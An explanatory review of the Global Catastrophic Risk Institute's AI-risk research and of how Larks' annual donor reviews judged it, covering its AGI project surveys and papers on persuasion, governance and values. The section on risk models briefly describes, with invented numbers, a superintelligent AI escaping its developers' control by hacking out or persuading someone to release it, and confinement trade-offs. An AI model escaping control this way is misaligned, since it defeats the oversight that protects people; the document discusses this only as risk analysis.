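# GCRI's AI risk research and the case for funding it in Larks' annual reviews, 2016 to 2021

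## GCRI and how Larks judged AI safety organisations

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a think tank that studies events which could severely damage or end human civilisation. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded it in 2011. Its staff work in different places, and there were only a handful of them from 2016 to 2021. In 2018 Baum was the only full-time researcher. A second full-timer joined in 2019, McKenna Fitzgerald joined as project manager and research assistant in 2020, and Andrea Owe became a research associate in 2021, the year Robert de Neufville left.

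Artificial intelligence is one of several subjects GCRI works on. In 2018 Baum, de Neufville and Barrett published a model of the probability of nuclear war, which breaks down the many ways one could start and includes a database of near misses. Baum also wrote that year about asteroids, including the possibility that a government mistakes an impact for a nuclear attack and retaliates. Detecting the asteroid in advance would remove most of that danger. Other work dealt with feeding people after a global disaster, the ethics of space exploration and the effects of nanotechnology. GCRI also does policy outreach to governments, and in 2019 it started an advising programme for people around the world who want to work on catastrophic risks.

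GCRI's AI work is mostly strategy research, meaning non-technical work on how advanced AI may arrive, who builds it and how societies could govern it. It usually concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people do. This research is part of AI safety, a field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Donors to the field struggle to judge what they fund, because the product is research, its benefit lies in the future, and nobody can observe how much a given paper reduced the risk.

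### The yearly reviews

Each December from 2016 to 2021, a writer with the forum name Larks posted a long review of the year's AI safety research on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Copies also appeared on LessWrong, a related site. Larks, who has a background in institutional investment, wrote the reviews for potential donors. Larks compared the job to that of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, and to that of a securities analyst, who reads what companies publish and judges whether they are worth the money.

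In 2016 Larks found evaluations of individual organisations but none that compared them. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy had reviewed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group doing mathematical work on AI safety, but had not compared donating to MIRI with donating to other organisations.

The first review covered about a dozen groups, some in a few lines. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, found it a useful overview of the papers even for people with no donation to make. By 2019 the review was long enough that Larks tagged each paper by topic and advised against reading from start to finish. *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review*, a response by an outside reader, opens with admiration for the amount of work Larks had done. The 2021 review had entries for more than 25 organisations.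 In it, Larks complained that collecting scattered information was crowding out the analysis, and ended with an advertisement for a research assistant.

The names used here (the 2016 review, the 2017 review and so on) follow the year of the research. The years are easy to mix up because the first review has 2016 in its title but "2017" in its Effective Altruism Forum address, and the second, *2017 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, has "2018" in its address.

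### From a year of papers to a donation

Larks began by collecting papers. Each review came out in December, before that month's output was complete, so Larks counted each year from December to November. The 2021 review covers 1 December 2020 to 30 November 2021, so GCRI's second survey of AGI projects, dated 31 December 2020, counts towards 2021.

Larks then judged each paper by how much it added, for instance to an understanding of the strategic landscape or to work on one of the technical problems an AGI would raise. Larks also considered replaceability, which is how likely it is that someone else would have produced the same work anyway. Funding a paper that ordinary AI researchers would have written for their own commercial reasons achieves very little for a safety donor, however good the paper is. GiveWell can estimate years of life saved and an analyst can look at profits, but Larks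 had no common unit for comparing papers and was open about relying on opinion.

For joint papers, Larks assumed in 2016 that the first author had usually done most of the work, and where an author had two affiliations, credited the existential risk organisation over the university. (An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.) In later reviews, Larks put each paper under its first author's organisation and only listed it under the others. This is a reasonable way to avoid counting papers twice, but it understates the work of a group whose staff often help on other people's papers, and GCRI ran a programme for this kind of collaboration.

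Larks then compared the output with the organisation's budget to get a sense of average cost-effectiveness. Larks wrote of having failed to reduce charity selection to a science, and of weighing productivity against resources subjectively instead. Average cost-effectiveness is also a limited guide for donors, because additional funding may achieve less per dollar. This was relevant to GCRI because Larks suspected that very small organisations scale worse than large ones, since they start with highly motivated founders and almost no coordination problems, and lose both advantages as they grow.

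The budget was also used for something closer to arithmetic, an estimate of runway: how long an organisation's cash and pledged funds would last at its planned spending. Larks treated runway as a measure of urgency. The 2018 review gives this formula:

runway = (cash and grants) ÷ (next year's budget − committed annual funding)

In the 2021 review the second term of the divisor has gone:

runway = (cash and grants) ÷ (next year's budget)

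The difference can be large. Suppose an organisation has $600,000 in cash and grants and a budget of $1 million, and a steady funder has separately committed $400,000 a year. The first formula gives a runway of one year, the second 0.6 of a year. The older version is nearer to what a donor wants to know, but it requires separating grants in hand from annual commitments, and any money included in both is counted twice. Larks seems to have dropped it quickly. In the 2019 review, MIRI has $9.35 million in hand and plans to spend $6.8 million, and the stated runway of 1.4 years is the first figure divided by the second. Runway figures from 2018 and from later years are therefore not strictly comparable, and Larks called them "suggestive only".

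Larks did not count large reserves in a charity's favour, because that money is not yet funding research and a charity that holds it has less need to convince donors of its value. In 2018 Larks gave limited credence to charities that wanted more than a year of reserves, and by 2021 the threshold had risen to about 18 months. GCRI's reserves in the 2021 review, at 1.7 years, exceeded both thresholds.

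Before publishing, Larks sent draft entries to the organisations, including GCRI. Sharing drafts catches errors, but it also gave the organisations some influence over what readers saw. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford, asked to stay out of the 2017 review, and Larks gave no verdict on it. In 2018 the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative asked Larks to remove its entry after publication, and Larks reluctantly did so. GCRI's case was milder, but it makes Larks' reasoning harder to check. In the 2018 review, Larks mentioned considerations that GCRI had shared in confidence and that may have affected the overall conclusion, but readers cannot tell what they were or whether they favoured GCRI.

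The last step was Larks' decision about where to donate that year. Larks published it in rot13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, because Larks wanted readers to reach their own conclusions before seeing someone else's. For example, TPEV decodes to GCRI. Applying the shift again restores the original text, so anyone can decode it in seconds.

### How the rules fell on GCRI

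Larks judged organisations on their papers and mostly ignored outreach, partly because interest in AI safety was growing fast and an outsider could hardly tell who deserved the credit. Larks also believed that progress comes from persuading AI researchers, and that good published work is what persuades them.

This rule disadvantaged GCRI. Baum had suggested to Larks that one of GCRI's main advantages was skill at stakeholder engagement, by which he meant dealing with the people and institutions whose choices affect a risk. In the 2016 review, Larks agreed that this skill was very important but found it hard to evaluate from outside and did not discuss it further. In later entries, Larks mentioned GCRI's policy outreach and advising programme but did not assess whether either worked.

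The attribution problem is real, and giving no credit is a consistent response to it, but Larks did not always do that. In the 2021 review, Larks credited the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, with unusual skill at connecting researchers to the British government, and called the ability of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, to make connections for people extremely valuable. Both are impressions of the kind of work Larks did not assess at GCRI, probably because Larks had no impression of GCRI's outreach.

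On the other hand, Larks' rule of rewarding publication suited GCRI, which published a great deal. After MIRI decided in 2018 to keep most of its results private by default, Larks found it very difficult to evaluate, but never had this problem with GCRI.

Larks neglected outreach because of a view, set out in the 2016 review and kept through 2021, that policy outreach to the general public was probably negative in expectation. The review acknowledged a respectable case for government action: AI risk looks like a negative externality, a cost that researchers impose on everyone else, and economists have standard remedies for those, such as taxes and liability rules. Larks rejected this case, arguing that officials consult outside experts when they make policy on technical subjects, so nothing useful would happen until leading machine learning researchers agreed that there was a problem. Larks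 thought that campaigning for regulation before then would make agreement less likely, because it would look like ignorant opposition to genetically modified food or nuclear power, create hostile camps like those over climate change, and make researchers who resented a safety law harder to win over to voluntary caution. Nuclear power was the only case Larks could think of where scientists were fairly content with punitive safety rules, and many of the people who first raised the alarm there were scientists.

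The argument applies to GCRI less than it first appears to. It is strongest against public campaigns and premature pushes for regulation. Larks' own theory calls for engagement with AI researchers, and one of the GCRI papers Larks liked best is about how to frame AI risk without alienating them. Outreach to governments is a mixed case, because if officials rely on outside experts, a think tank that briefs them carefully is one way for expert opinion to reach policy. GCRI's engagement could therefore be useful even on Larks' premises, but the scoring left it out.

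Larks also restricted the reviews to AI. Larks mentioned work on other existential risks and warned that readers who care about those risks might have different priorities, but repeatedly disclaimed the expertise to judge that work. This excluded much of GCRI's research. Of the nine GCRI papers Larks described in the 2018 review, three were about AI. The figure was one of three in 2019, two of four in 2020, and five of six items in 2021.

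Larks reasonably declined to grade papers on asteroids, but the GCRI entries give the organisation's whole spending, with no estimate of the share that went on AI. Larks did estimate that share for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge group with a similar spread of topics, putting it at a bit less than half of the budget in the 2017 review. The same correction for GCRI would have made its AI research look even cheaper.

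Larks judged organisations, whereas some funders prefer to back brilliant individuals. Larks thought the organisational approach kept institutions accountable, and worried that backing individuals favours skilled talkers and friends of the funder. Larks considered track records a safer guide, even though they put new groups at a disadvantage, and thought those groups could look to donors who knew them personally until they had results to show. GCRI, founded in 2011 and outside the Berkeley social scene, had a good deal to gain from this approach. Larks also had a mild preference for projects outside the San Francisco Bay Area. But Baum seems to have been responsible for a large majority of GCRI's output in 2018, so judging the organisation that year was close to judging him, and its track record was little guide to how new hires would perform.

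In 2021 Larks added a poll asking each organisation which other group it would most like to see funded. The clear winner was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes grants to people and projects, many of them in AI safety, on behalf of donors. Larks pointed out that such a poll may favour well-known and socially central organisations. GCRI is small and dispersed, and is neither well known nor socially central.

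### Disclosures

Larks had been a summer fellow at MIRI under its earlier name and had once applied for a job at FHI. In the 2017 review, Larks reported friends at MIRI, FHI, CSER, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley and AI Impacts, a small forecasting group, but none at GCRI. The 2018 review has much the same list, again without GCRI. Larks advised readers worried about bias to give extra weight to the groups where Larks had no friends, while bearing in mind that Larks also knew less about them. Friendship is therefore unlikely to explain any praise Larks gave GCRI in those two years.

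By the 2021 review, Larks had many conflicts of interest. Another ethical obligation prevented Larks from disclosing some of them individually. Larks told readers to assume a possible conflict over every organisation in the review, and asked them not to treat that year's donation decision as a recommendation. Readers can't tell whether GCRI was among the conflicts, so they can no longer use the correction for bias that Larks suggested in 2017.

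## The 2017 and 2020 surveys of AGI projects

GCRI twice tried to list every project working towards AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72. A grant from Gordon Irlam's charitable foundation helped fund the second survey.

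Earlier surveys covered technical questions, such as how each system worked and which approaches looked promising, and usually picked well-known examples. Baum wanted to know who was building AGI, where and for what purpose. People writing about AGI policy mostly had to guess. Many assumed, for instance, that projects would race each other and skimp on safety. In a 2016 game-theoretic model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, such a race gets more dangerous if more projects take part, each strongly prefers its own AGI to a rival's, and they are about equally capable. A survey can count projects and compare their goals, but capability turned out to be much harder to measure.

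### How GCRI found the projects

For both surveys, the researchers looked for projects in older technical surveys, the AGI community's journal and conference proceedings, and keyword search results. In 2020 they also used Crunchbase, a database of companies; GitHub, a site where programmers share code; and suggestions from readers of the first survey. They used only public information and searched only in English.

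A project qualified if it called itself an AGI project or was trying to build something that people regard as AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. Computer simulations of whole brains counted as AGI, so the list included Blue Brain, a Swiss neuroscience project. A project also needed some public sign of activity in the past three years, such as a paper or a website update, but it did not have to show progress. Uber AI Labs counts as active in 2020 even though Uber closed it that year.

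Fitzgerald and colleagues left out safety groups such as MIRI and CHAI because those groups were not trying to build AGI. They also left out 39 projects that advertised AGI but showed little sign of working on it. Some of those may have used the term only to attract attention.

The most important exclusion was deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Projects that worked only on deep learning and related techniques did not qualify unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. There was too much of this work to review each project, and researchers disagreed about whether it could lead to AGI.

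### What the surveys recorded

Each project has a short entry with links to the evidence, and codes for seven attributes. These are the 2020 definitions, which differ slightly from Baum's originals:

- Institution: academic, government, nonprofit, private corporation, public corporation (one that issues public stock) or none. Some projects have two.
- Open-source code: "yes" if anyone can download at least some of the project's AGI code, "restricted" if the project supplies it on request, and otherwise "no".
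- Military connections: "yes" for any link at all, including military funding for basic research. A project gets "no" only if it says that it does not work with militaries. The rest are "unspecified".
- Nationality: one lead country, where the project's leadership is, plus any partner countries.
- Stated goals: humanitarian, intellectualist (building AGI for the sake of knowledge), profit, transhumanist (benefiting advanced biological or mechanical beings, perhaps including the AGI), ecocentric or animal welfare. A project can have several. Only explicit statements count, so a company that never mentions profit as its goal does not get the profit code.
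- Engagement on safety: "active" for dedicated work on AGI safety, "moderate" for acknowledging the issue without such work, "dismissive" for arguing that the concerns are misguided, and "unspecified" where the evidence doesn't settle it.
- Size: five bands, from small (about five full-time staff or fewer) to large (about 50 or more). The coders also considered funding, publications and other indicators.

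### Coding AIXI

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent, devised by Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University. The agent considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives simpler explanations more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. This would take infinite computing power, so nobody can build AIXI itself, but researchers have written programs that approximate it.

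Most of AIXI was easy to classify. The project is academic, Australian and small, with no partner institutions and some code on GitHub. Its military connections are listed as "unspecified". Baum had also marked its goals "unspecified" in 2017, but Fitzgerald and colleagues changed this to "humanitarian", citing a book in which Hutter wrote that human-level AI "would have enormous implications on our society" and was worth pursuing for its benefits. This is thin evidence of a humanitarian goal, but it is at least an explicit statement by the project's leader.

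Both surveys marked AIXI's engagement on safety as "unspecified", although researchers at the Australian National University, including Hutter, were publishing papers on AGI safety at the time. That label could be defended on a strict reading, because it applies to the project, and a safety paper from the same university is not necessarily part of AIXI.

The coders were less strict with other projects. They rated Leabra, a project that models the brain, "active" because of a 2017 paper with some initial ideas about making brain-like AGI safer. In the introduction to the entries, the same paper is the reason for rating Leabra "moderate" instead. They rated Facebook's CommAI "moderate" because Facebook had helped to found the Partnership on AI, which expresses concern about safety. They rated Cognitive Science & Solutions, a small company, "active" because it described its AI as trustworthy,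 explainable, reliable and repeatable. By these standards, AIXI should also have been rated "active".

This matters for more than one entry because more than half of the projects in 2020 were "unspecified" on safety. Fitzgerald and colleagues group these with the dismissive projects as "not engaged" in their overview chart.

### What changed between 2017 and 2020

Most of the increase from 45 projects to 72 came from better searching rather than growth in the number of projects. Of the 39 projects new to the second survey, 24 had already been active in 2017, but Baum had missed them. Of the same 39, 14 came from Crunchbase, 11 from GitHub and one from a reader's suggestion. The old search methods would have found only 13.

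Fitzgerald and colleagues rebuilt the 2017 list using everything they had since learned, which raised it from 45 projects to 70, and recoded the original 45 under the new definitions. The rebuilt list makes it possible to distinguish what the first survey missed from how the field had changed by the 2020 survey, which counted 72 projects.

| | Found by the 2017 survey | Active in 2017, as known in 2020 | Active in 2020 |
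|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Countries with a lead or partner role | 30 | 36 | 37 |
| Private corporation | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Public corporation | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Academic | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Nonprofit | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Government | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| No institution | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Code openly available | 25 | 32 | 33 |
| Known military connections | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Humanitarian goal | 19 | 33 | 38 |
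| Intellectualist goal | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| Profit goal | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Active on safety | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Moderate on safety | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Dismissive on safety | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Unspecified on safety | 26 | 39 | 38 |
| Small or small-medium | 25 | 49 | 53 |
| Medium | 14 | 15 | 13 |
| Medium-large or large | 6 | 6 | 6 |

(Some projects have two types of institution or several goals, so those rows don't add up to the totals.)

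Baum's 2017 survey mainly missed small companies. It found 11 of at least 32 private corporations, but all six of the largest projects. The real changes over the three years were modest. Academic projects fell from 21 to 15, mostly because their leaders retired or moved to other work. Three projects with military connections became inactive, while two Chinese projects gained them through an academy of military medicine.

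The count of 72 projects is a minimum. Six of the companies active in 2017 had no public presence until later, so the 2017 survey could not have found them, and the 2020 survey suggested that about as many might still have had no public presence in 2020.

### What the authors concluded for policy

Fitzgerald and colleagues were fairly hopeful that projects could cooperate. Of the 72 projects, 32 were led from the United States and most of the others from allied countries, which would make an international agreement easier. Five were led from China. Many projects shared staff or a parent organisation, and DeepMind and OpenAI were doing safety research together. Most projects that stated a goal wanted to benefit humanity, advance knowledge or both, which gave them less reason to fight over whose AGI came first. But Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledged that the newly identified companies had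 fewer ties to other projects and published less code, which could mean more competition.

The surveys recommended a different approach for each kind of institution. Universities could set up boards to review dangerous research, as they already do for experiments on people. Companies needed better corporate governance and the right financial incentives. Open-source code made regulation harder, because people anywhere could work on it. Since no government seemed to be running a large AGI project for strategic advantage, governments looked more likely to regulate AGI than to build it.

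In 2017, Baum asked whether long-term work on AGI could also make money in the short term, since that would speed up corporate research and make companies less willing to accept restrictions. The 2020 survey found only hints of this, but the leading developers now routinely sell general-purpose models while they build stronger ones.

The conclusion about academics and safety is weaker. In 2017 Baum reported that academic projects were less likely than corporate ones to be active on safety, and the 2020 survey repeats the criticism of academics. Yet in 2020, 19 of the 42 purely corporate projects (45%) were active or moderate on safety, compared with 5 of the 13 purely academic ones (38%). That gap is small given that there were only 13 academic projects. It reverses if only projects coded "active" in the survey's entries are counted, which gives 9 of the 42 corporate projects (21%) and 4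 of the 13 academic ones (31%). Recoding AIXI alone as active would raise the academic count to 5.

### Larks' verdicts

In the 2017 review, Larks praised the scale of Baum's effort but wanted the survey to separate projects by capacity and credibility. A donor cannot learn much about who might build AGI from a list that includes both DeepMind and someone's hobby project.

Larks noted in the 2021 review that for-profit projects claimed ethical aims more often than academic ones did. The 2020 entries support this, with 26 of 45 corporate projects stating humanitarian goals, compared with 6 of 15 academic ones. These figures are doubtful evidence of motives. The survey coded Graphen, an AI company, as humanitarian for wanting to "make an impact in real life!", and only three of the 45 corporate projects stated that they wanted to make a profit. Companies write mission statements to appeal to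 customers and recruits, while academics more often just describe their research.

Larks also called the coding partly subjective. The survey itself describes its results as one take on the field, and it reports no test of whether independent coders would agree. Susaro, a small company, was rated "active" on safety although its founder had dismissed a whole class of AGI doomsday scenarios as logically incoherent. The rating follows the coding rules, under which "active" overrides "dismissive", but the chart doesn't show that the founder had been dismissive.

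Larks knew of no comparable work. Nobody else seemed about to produce such a survey, which strengthens the case for funding GCRI. Later papers on the safety and ethics of AGI cite both editions as an inventory of the field.

### Did the surveys pick out the leaders?

The complaint about capacity can now be tested. In 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For surveys based on reading websites, both did well to include OpenAI and Google's DeepMind and to rate them large, humanitarian and active on safety.

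But only four projects were "large" in 2020, and the other two were Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, both brain-simulation efforts led from the same Swiss university. Neither is a leading AI developer now. The size scale stops at about 50 staff, so it can't be used to rank the four. The OpenAI entry mentions Microsoft's $1 billion investment, a strong sign of capacity, but leaves out GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had announced a few months earlier.

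The 2020 survey could not have included Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, or Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, which dates from 2023.

Other gaps were avoidable. Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded Google Brain as too focused on narrow AI, and Google merged it with DeepMind in 2023. They found no AGI projects at Amazon or Alibaba, which have both since built general-purpose models. Microsoft's AI research group was medium-large, Facebook's CommAI medium, and the Baidu and Tencent groups small-medium. Fitzgerald and colleagues had warned that if AGI could come from deep learning, the field would look substantially different from how they described it. The leading systems of 2026 are all built with deep learning, so the warning was correct and the exclusion weakened the survey.

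So Larks was right, and separating the projects would also have changed one of the survey's main findings, that most projects neglect safety. Three of the six largest projects in 2020 (DeepMind, OpenAI and Vicarious, a robotics company) were active on safety, compared with 15 of the other 66. The finding was correct as a count of projects, but it gave DeepMind the same weight as a pseudonymous programmer's plan for uploading minds.

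The 2020 survey can be defended for not judging capacity, since that would have meant taking a side on deep learning when experts disagreed. It called size a rough and possibly misleading proxy and left capacity to future work. But Larks had raised the problem three years earlier, and a separate table of the best-funded projects would have required no view on deep learning.

The surveys probably also understated China's work on AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues thought the Chinese government's AI plans mainly concerned narrow AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, later disagreed after examining scientific papers published in Chinese and English from 2018 to 2022. It traced China's aim of building AGI to the government's 2017 plan, and found enough research on precursor technologies to conclude that the aim was genuine. English-language searches for self-described AGI projects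 would have missed much of this research.

The CSET study covers one country's research and is not an update of the surveys. GCRI does not appear to have published a third edition, and nobody else seems to have repeated the worldwide count.

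## GCRI's other AI papers and Larks' verdicts on them

Besides the two surveys, Larks described 14 of GCRI's AI papers over the six reviews. Hardly any are technical. Most deal with how to persuade AI researchers to take safety seriously, how to estimate the risk, whose values an AI should follow, or how companies and governments should manage the technology.

### Persuasion

The AI paper that impressed Larks most was Baum's *On the Promotion of Safe and Socially Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Baum observes that the AI field rewards capability and pays little attention to social effects, so somebody has to motivate developers to choose safer designs. Extrinsic measures, such as regulations and financial incentives, change what researchers do whether or not they care about safety, while intrinsic measures make them want to build safe systems. Earlier work had concentrated on extrinsic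 measures, but Baum argues that intrinsic motivation matters at least as much, partly because it can determine whether a regulation works, since people who resent a rule look for ways around it.

The wording of the message and who delivers it then matter a lot. Baum objects to calling AI development an "arms race" because the phrase implies that speed is the goal and undermines any culture of safety. He also suggests the armed forces and the car industry as unexpected allies, since both suffer when their machines behave unpredictably.

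Larks wrote in the 2016 review that this paper had significantly informed Larks' thinking, and a year later still called its criticisms of arms-race language insightful, convincing and actionable. The paper may also have influenced Larks' argument elsewhere in the 2016 review that researchers who resent safety laws will be harder to win over. But Baum wanted both kinds of measure, whereas Larks used the point about resentment to argue against pushing for regulation before experts agreed.

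Larks was less convinced by *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2017). AI experts who worry about present harms such as discrimination often clash with those who worry about future superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than humans). Baum thinks the dispute should instead be between everyone who wants AI to benefit society and those who pursue it for intellectual interest. The first group could then work together on changing the field's norms, on technical methods that make any AI more beneficial, and on policy.

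Larks doubted that anyone would accept the deal, because people with long-term worries spent little time attacking near-term ones and so had little to give up, while getting near-term critics to stop their attacks seemed about as hard as converting them. That last claim seems wrong, since most people leave alone plenty of causes they don't share. The objection also has little bearing on the joint work Baum proposed, which doesn't require anyone to change their mind about superintelligence. In 2021 Charlotte Stix and CSER's Matthijs Maas made a similar proposal in *Bridging the gap*, arguing that the two camps could support the same policies for different reasons.

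Baum returned to the theme in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020), which suggests that both camps could take an interest in AI that falls between today's systems and those of the distant future. He looked for evidence in four areas, including corporate development and military use, and found partial support. Larks summarised the paper without judging it, but the 2020 review contains a better objection to this line of work. Larks repeated a speculation, read elsewhere, that talk of near-term ethics might act as an immune response to concern about extinction. A company asked about long-term safety can reply that it takes AI ethics very seriously and is working on privacy. If so, bringing the camps together could do harm.

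Two papers from 2018 deal with people who reject the worry about superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool*, Baum accepts that most of the scepticism so far is honest, but expects companies to exploit it if regulation threatens their profits. The tobacco and chemical industries did this, and so did opponents of action on global warming. AI companies would find it easier, because the evidence about superintelligence really is uncertain and they could quote many sincere sceptics.

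*Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* surveys ways to prevent misinformation about superintelligence and to correct it after it has spread. Baum sees high value in prevention because false beliefs are hard to correct once people hold them. Larks found the material on correction quite sophisticated, but doubted that popular or state pressure would do much for AI safety.

Larks' main complaint was that virtually all the bad actors in both papers were right-wing groups. This is fair by Baum's own standards, because if a phrase like "arms race" can alienate AI researchers, so can a politically one-sided list of bad actors. The imbalance is partly historical, since the best-documented campaigns of manufactured doubt protected industries that American conservatives also defended, but Baum could have included misinformation about genetically modified food. Larks had made a similar complaint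 about a GCRI ethics paper the year before.

Larks also wanted Baum to discuss regulatory capture, where established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Later events provided examples for both Larks and Baum. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to license developers of powerful models, and critics accused him of trying to shut out smaller rivals. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a Californian bill on catastrophic AI risks, and some other opponents dismissed those risks as science fiction.

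### Risk models

Barrett and Baum's *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (2016) uses a fault tree, a method engineers use for nuclear reactors. The tree starts with the disaster at the top and works down through the events that could produce it. An AND gate joins events that must all happen to cause the one above, and an OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough. At an AND gate, the analyst multiplies the events' probabilities, each conditional on the others. Barrett and Baum focused on an AI that becomes superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself, and included the points at which people could intervene.

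A much simplified tree with invented numbers shows how this can help developers decide which risk to reduce first. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone builds such an AI, and a 30% chance that its goals are harmful. It can escape its developers' control either by hacking its way out (20%) or by talking someone into releasing it (30%). If the two routes are independent, the chance of escape is 1 − (0.8 × 0.7), or 44%, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.44, or 6.6%. Halving the risk from hacking lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 5.6%, while halving the risk from persuasion lowers it to 4.8%. If both cost the same, the developers should work on persuasion first.

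Larks called the paper very methodical and thought industry was unlikely to produce anything like it. Both points seem right, but the second is weak praise, because another safety researcher was more likely than industry to do similar work. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy did something comparable in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, multiplying the probabilities of six premises to estimate a risk of about 5% by 2070. Barrett and Baum published five years earlier, but they offered their model as a foundation for such estimates and left the numbers for later.

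Baum, Barrett and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, did add numbers in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, which Larks covered in the 2018 review. They took a published dispute between Nick Bostrom, the founder of FHI, and Ben Goertzel, an AGI developer who thinks Bostrom exaggerates the danger. The paper reduces it to three questions:

- Can humans evaluate what values an AI holds?
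- Can humans create an AI with values they would approve of?
- Could an AI arrive at such values by itself?

Baum and colleagues turned each man's statements into probabilities, then assigned their own probabilities to which of the two was right.

That last step confused Larks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 80% if Bostrom is right and 10% if Goertzel is. An analyst who gives Bostrom a 30% chance of being right gets (0.3 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.1), or 31%. A colleague who gives him 60% gets 52%. The results differ only because the two analysts trust Bostrom to different degrees. By the law of total probability, a consistent analyst who accepted those inputs already believed the result, so the experts seem to have contributed only the range.

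The objection is correct about perfectly consistent analysts, but real ones can learn something from the arithmetic. Suppose a catastrophe requires a bad answer to all three questions, and Bostrom puts each bad answer at 90% and Goertzel at 30%. Multiplying gives a probability of catastrophe of 73% for Bostrom and about 3% for Goertzel. An analyst who thinks one of them is right about everything, but can't tell which, should say 38%. An analyst who instead averages their probabilities for each question gets 60% for each bad answer and 22% for the catastrophe. So it matters a lot whether being right on one question makes an expert more likely to be right on the others, and few people will have thought about that before doing the calculation.

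Besides individual credences, the paper finds that the best strength of confinement, meaning how tightly developers isolate an AI, depends on the balance between the first two questions. Isolation gives people more time to examine an AI's values, but it prevents the interaction with people that, in Goertzel's view, makes an AI more likely to acquire good values.

I­n my judgement the weaker step comes earlier. Bostrom and Goertzel wrote mostly in words, and somebody else chose the percentages.

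### Whose values an AI should follow

Some researchers hope to avoid choosing an ethical theory for an AI by having it follow the combined views of society. One version is coherent extrapolated volition, MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Baum argues that society has no single combined view to follow. The designers must first decide whose views count (standing), how to measure them (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). The AI can't make these decisions itself, because it has no values to base them on until they are made. In Larks' summary, this leaves the programmers so much freedom that they might as well have picked the ethics themselves.

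Larks was not fully convinced, and cited the law of large numbers. If each person's moral view is the truth plus a random error, averaging many views cancels the errors, even when nobody can check the result. For instance, if 10,000 people are typically off by 20 points on some moral scale, and their errors are independent, their average will typically be off by 0.2 points.

The argument for averaging works only if people's errors don't all lean the same way. If everyone is biased by 15 points in one direction, the average will be about 15 points off however many people take part. Moral errors are often shared in this way, and a poll of free citizens in a slave-owning society would have produced a confident wrong answer about slavery. It would also have left out the slaves. This is Baum's problem of standing, and averaging can't solve it because someone has to choose the voters first. Larks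 seems to have seen this. The discussion of standing was Larks' favourite part of the paper, and Larks regarded it as a problem that needs a philosophical solution rather than a machine learning one.

Andrea Owe and Baum returned to the question of standing in 2021. *Moral Consideration of Nonhumans in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* reviews academic research, statements of AI principles and some AI projects, and finds that the field mostly ignores nonhumans. The main exception is research on the moral status of AI itself. The paper argues that nonhumans deserve some weight for their own sake, but takes no position on which ones or how much. *The Ethics of Sustainability for Artificial Intelligence*, also by Owe and Baum, finds that work on AI and sustainability mostly aims to preserve the environment for human use, and calls for a less human-centred approach that extends into the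 distant future. Their *Artificial Intelligence Needs Environmental Ethics* raises questions such as whether artificial life counts towards biodiversity.

Larks summarised each of the three papers in a sentence or two and passed no judgement. The paper on nonhumans deserved more, because if an advanced AI ever locks in a set of values, leaving out animals or digital minds could be an enormous moral disaster. Larks had also praised discussion of the same issue in 2017. The brevity is easier to defend for the other two papers, which have less to do with making AGI safe.

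### Lessons from other risks, and governance

The 2019 review's GCRI entry included only one AI paper, *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks* (Baum and colleagues, 2019), which looks at biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids. One lesson is that the severity of a risk is often not enough to make people act on it. Another is that the success of efforts to reduce a risk often depends on whether the people who stand to lose from them agree to take part. Larks noted the attention to expert consensus and vested interests but did not assess the paper's argument, although it supports Larks' belief that safety depends on winning over AI researchers.

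*Artificial Interdisciplinarity* (Baum, 2020) is about using AI to help with interdisciplinary research, first through better search engines and later by summarising papers, which language models now do routinely. Larks filed it under near-term AI, again without a verdict.

Robert de Neufville and Baum's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is a primer for people who write about AI races without much background in social science. It separates situations where each party's self-interest already favours the common good from situations where it doesn't. For example, developers who all want a shared technical standard only need to coordinate on one, but if they would all be safer with longer testing and each gains by releasing early, something has to change their incentives. De Neufville and Baum consider government regulation, private markets and self-organised communities as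 solutions. Larks said only that the ideas apply to both current AI and AGI.

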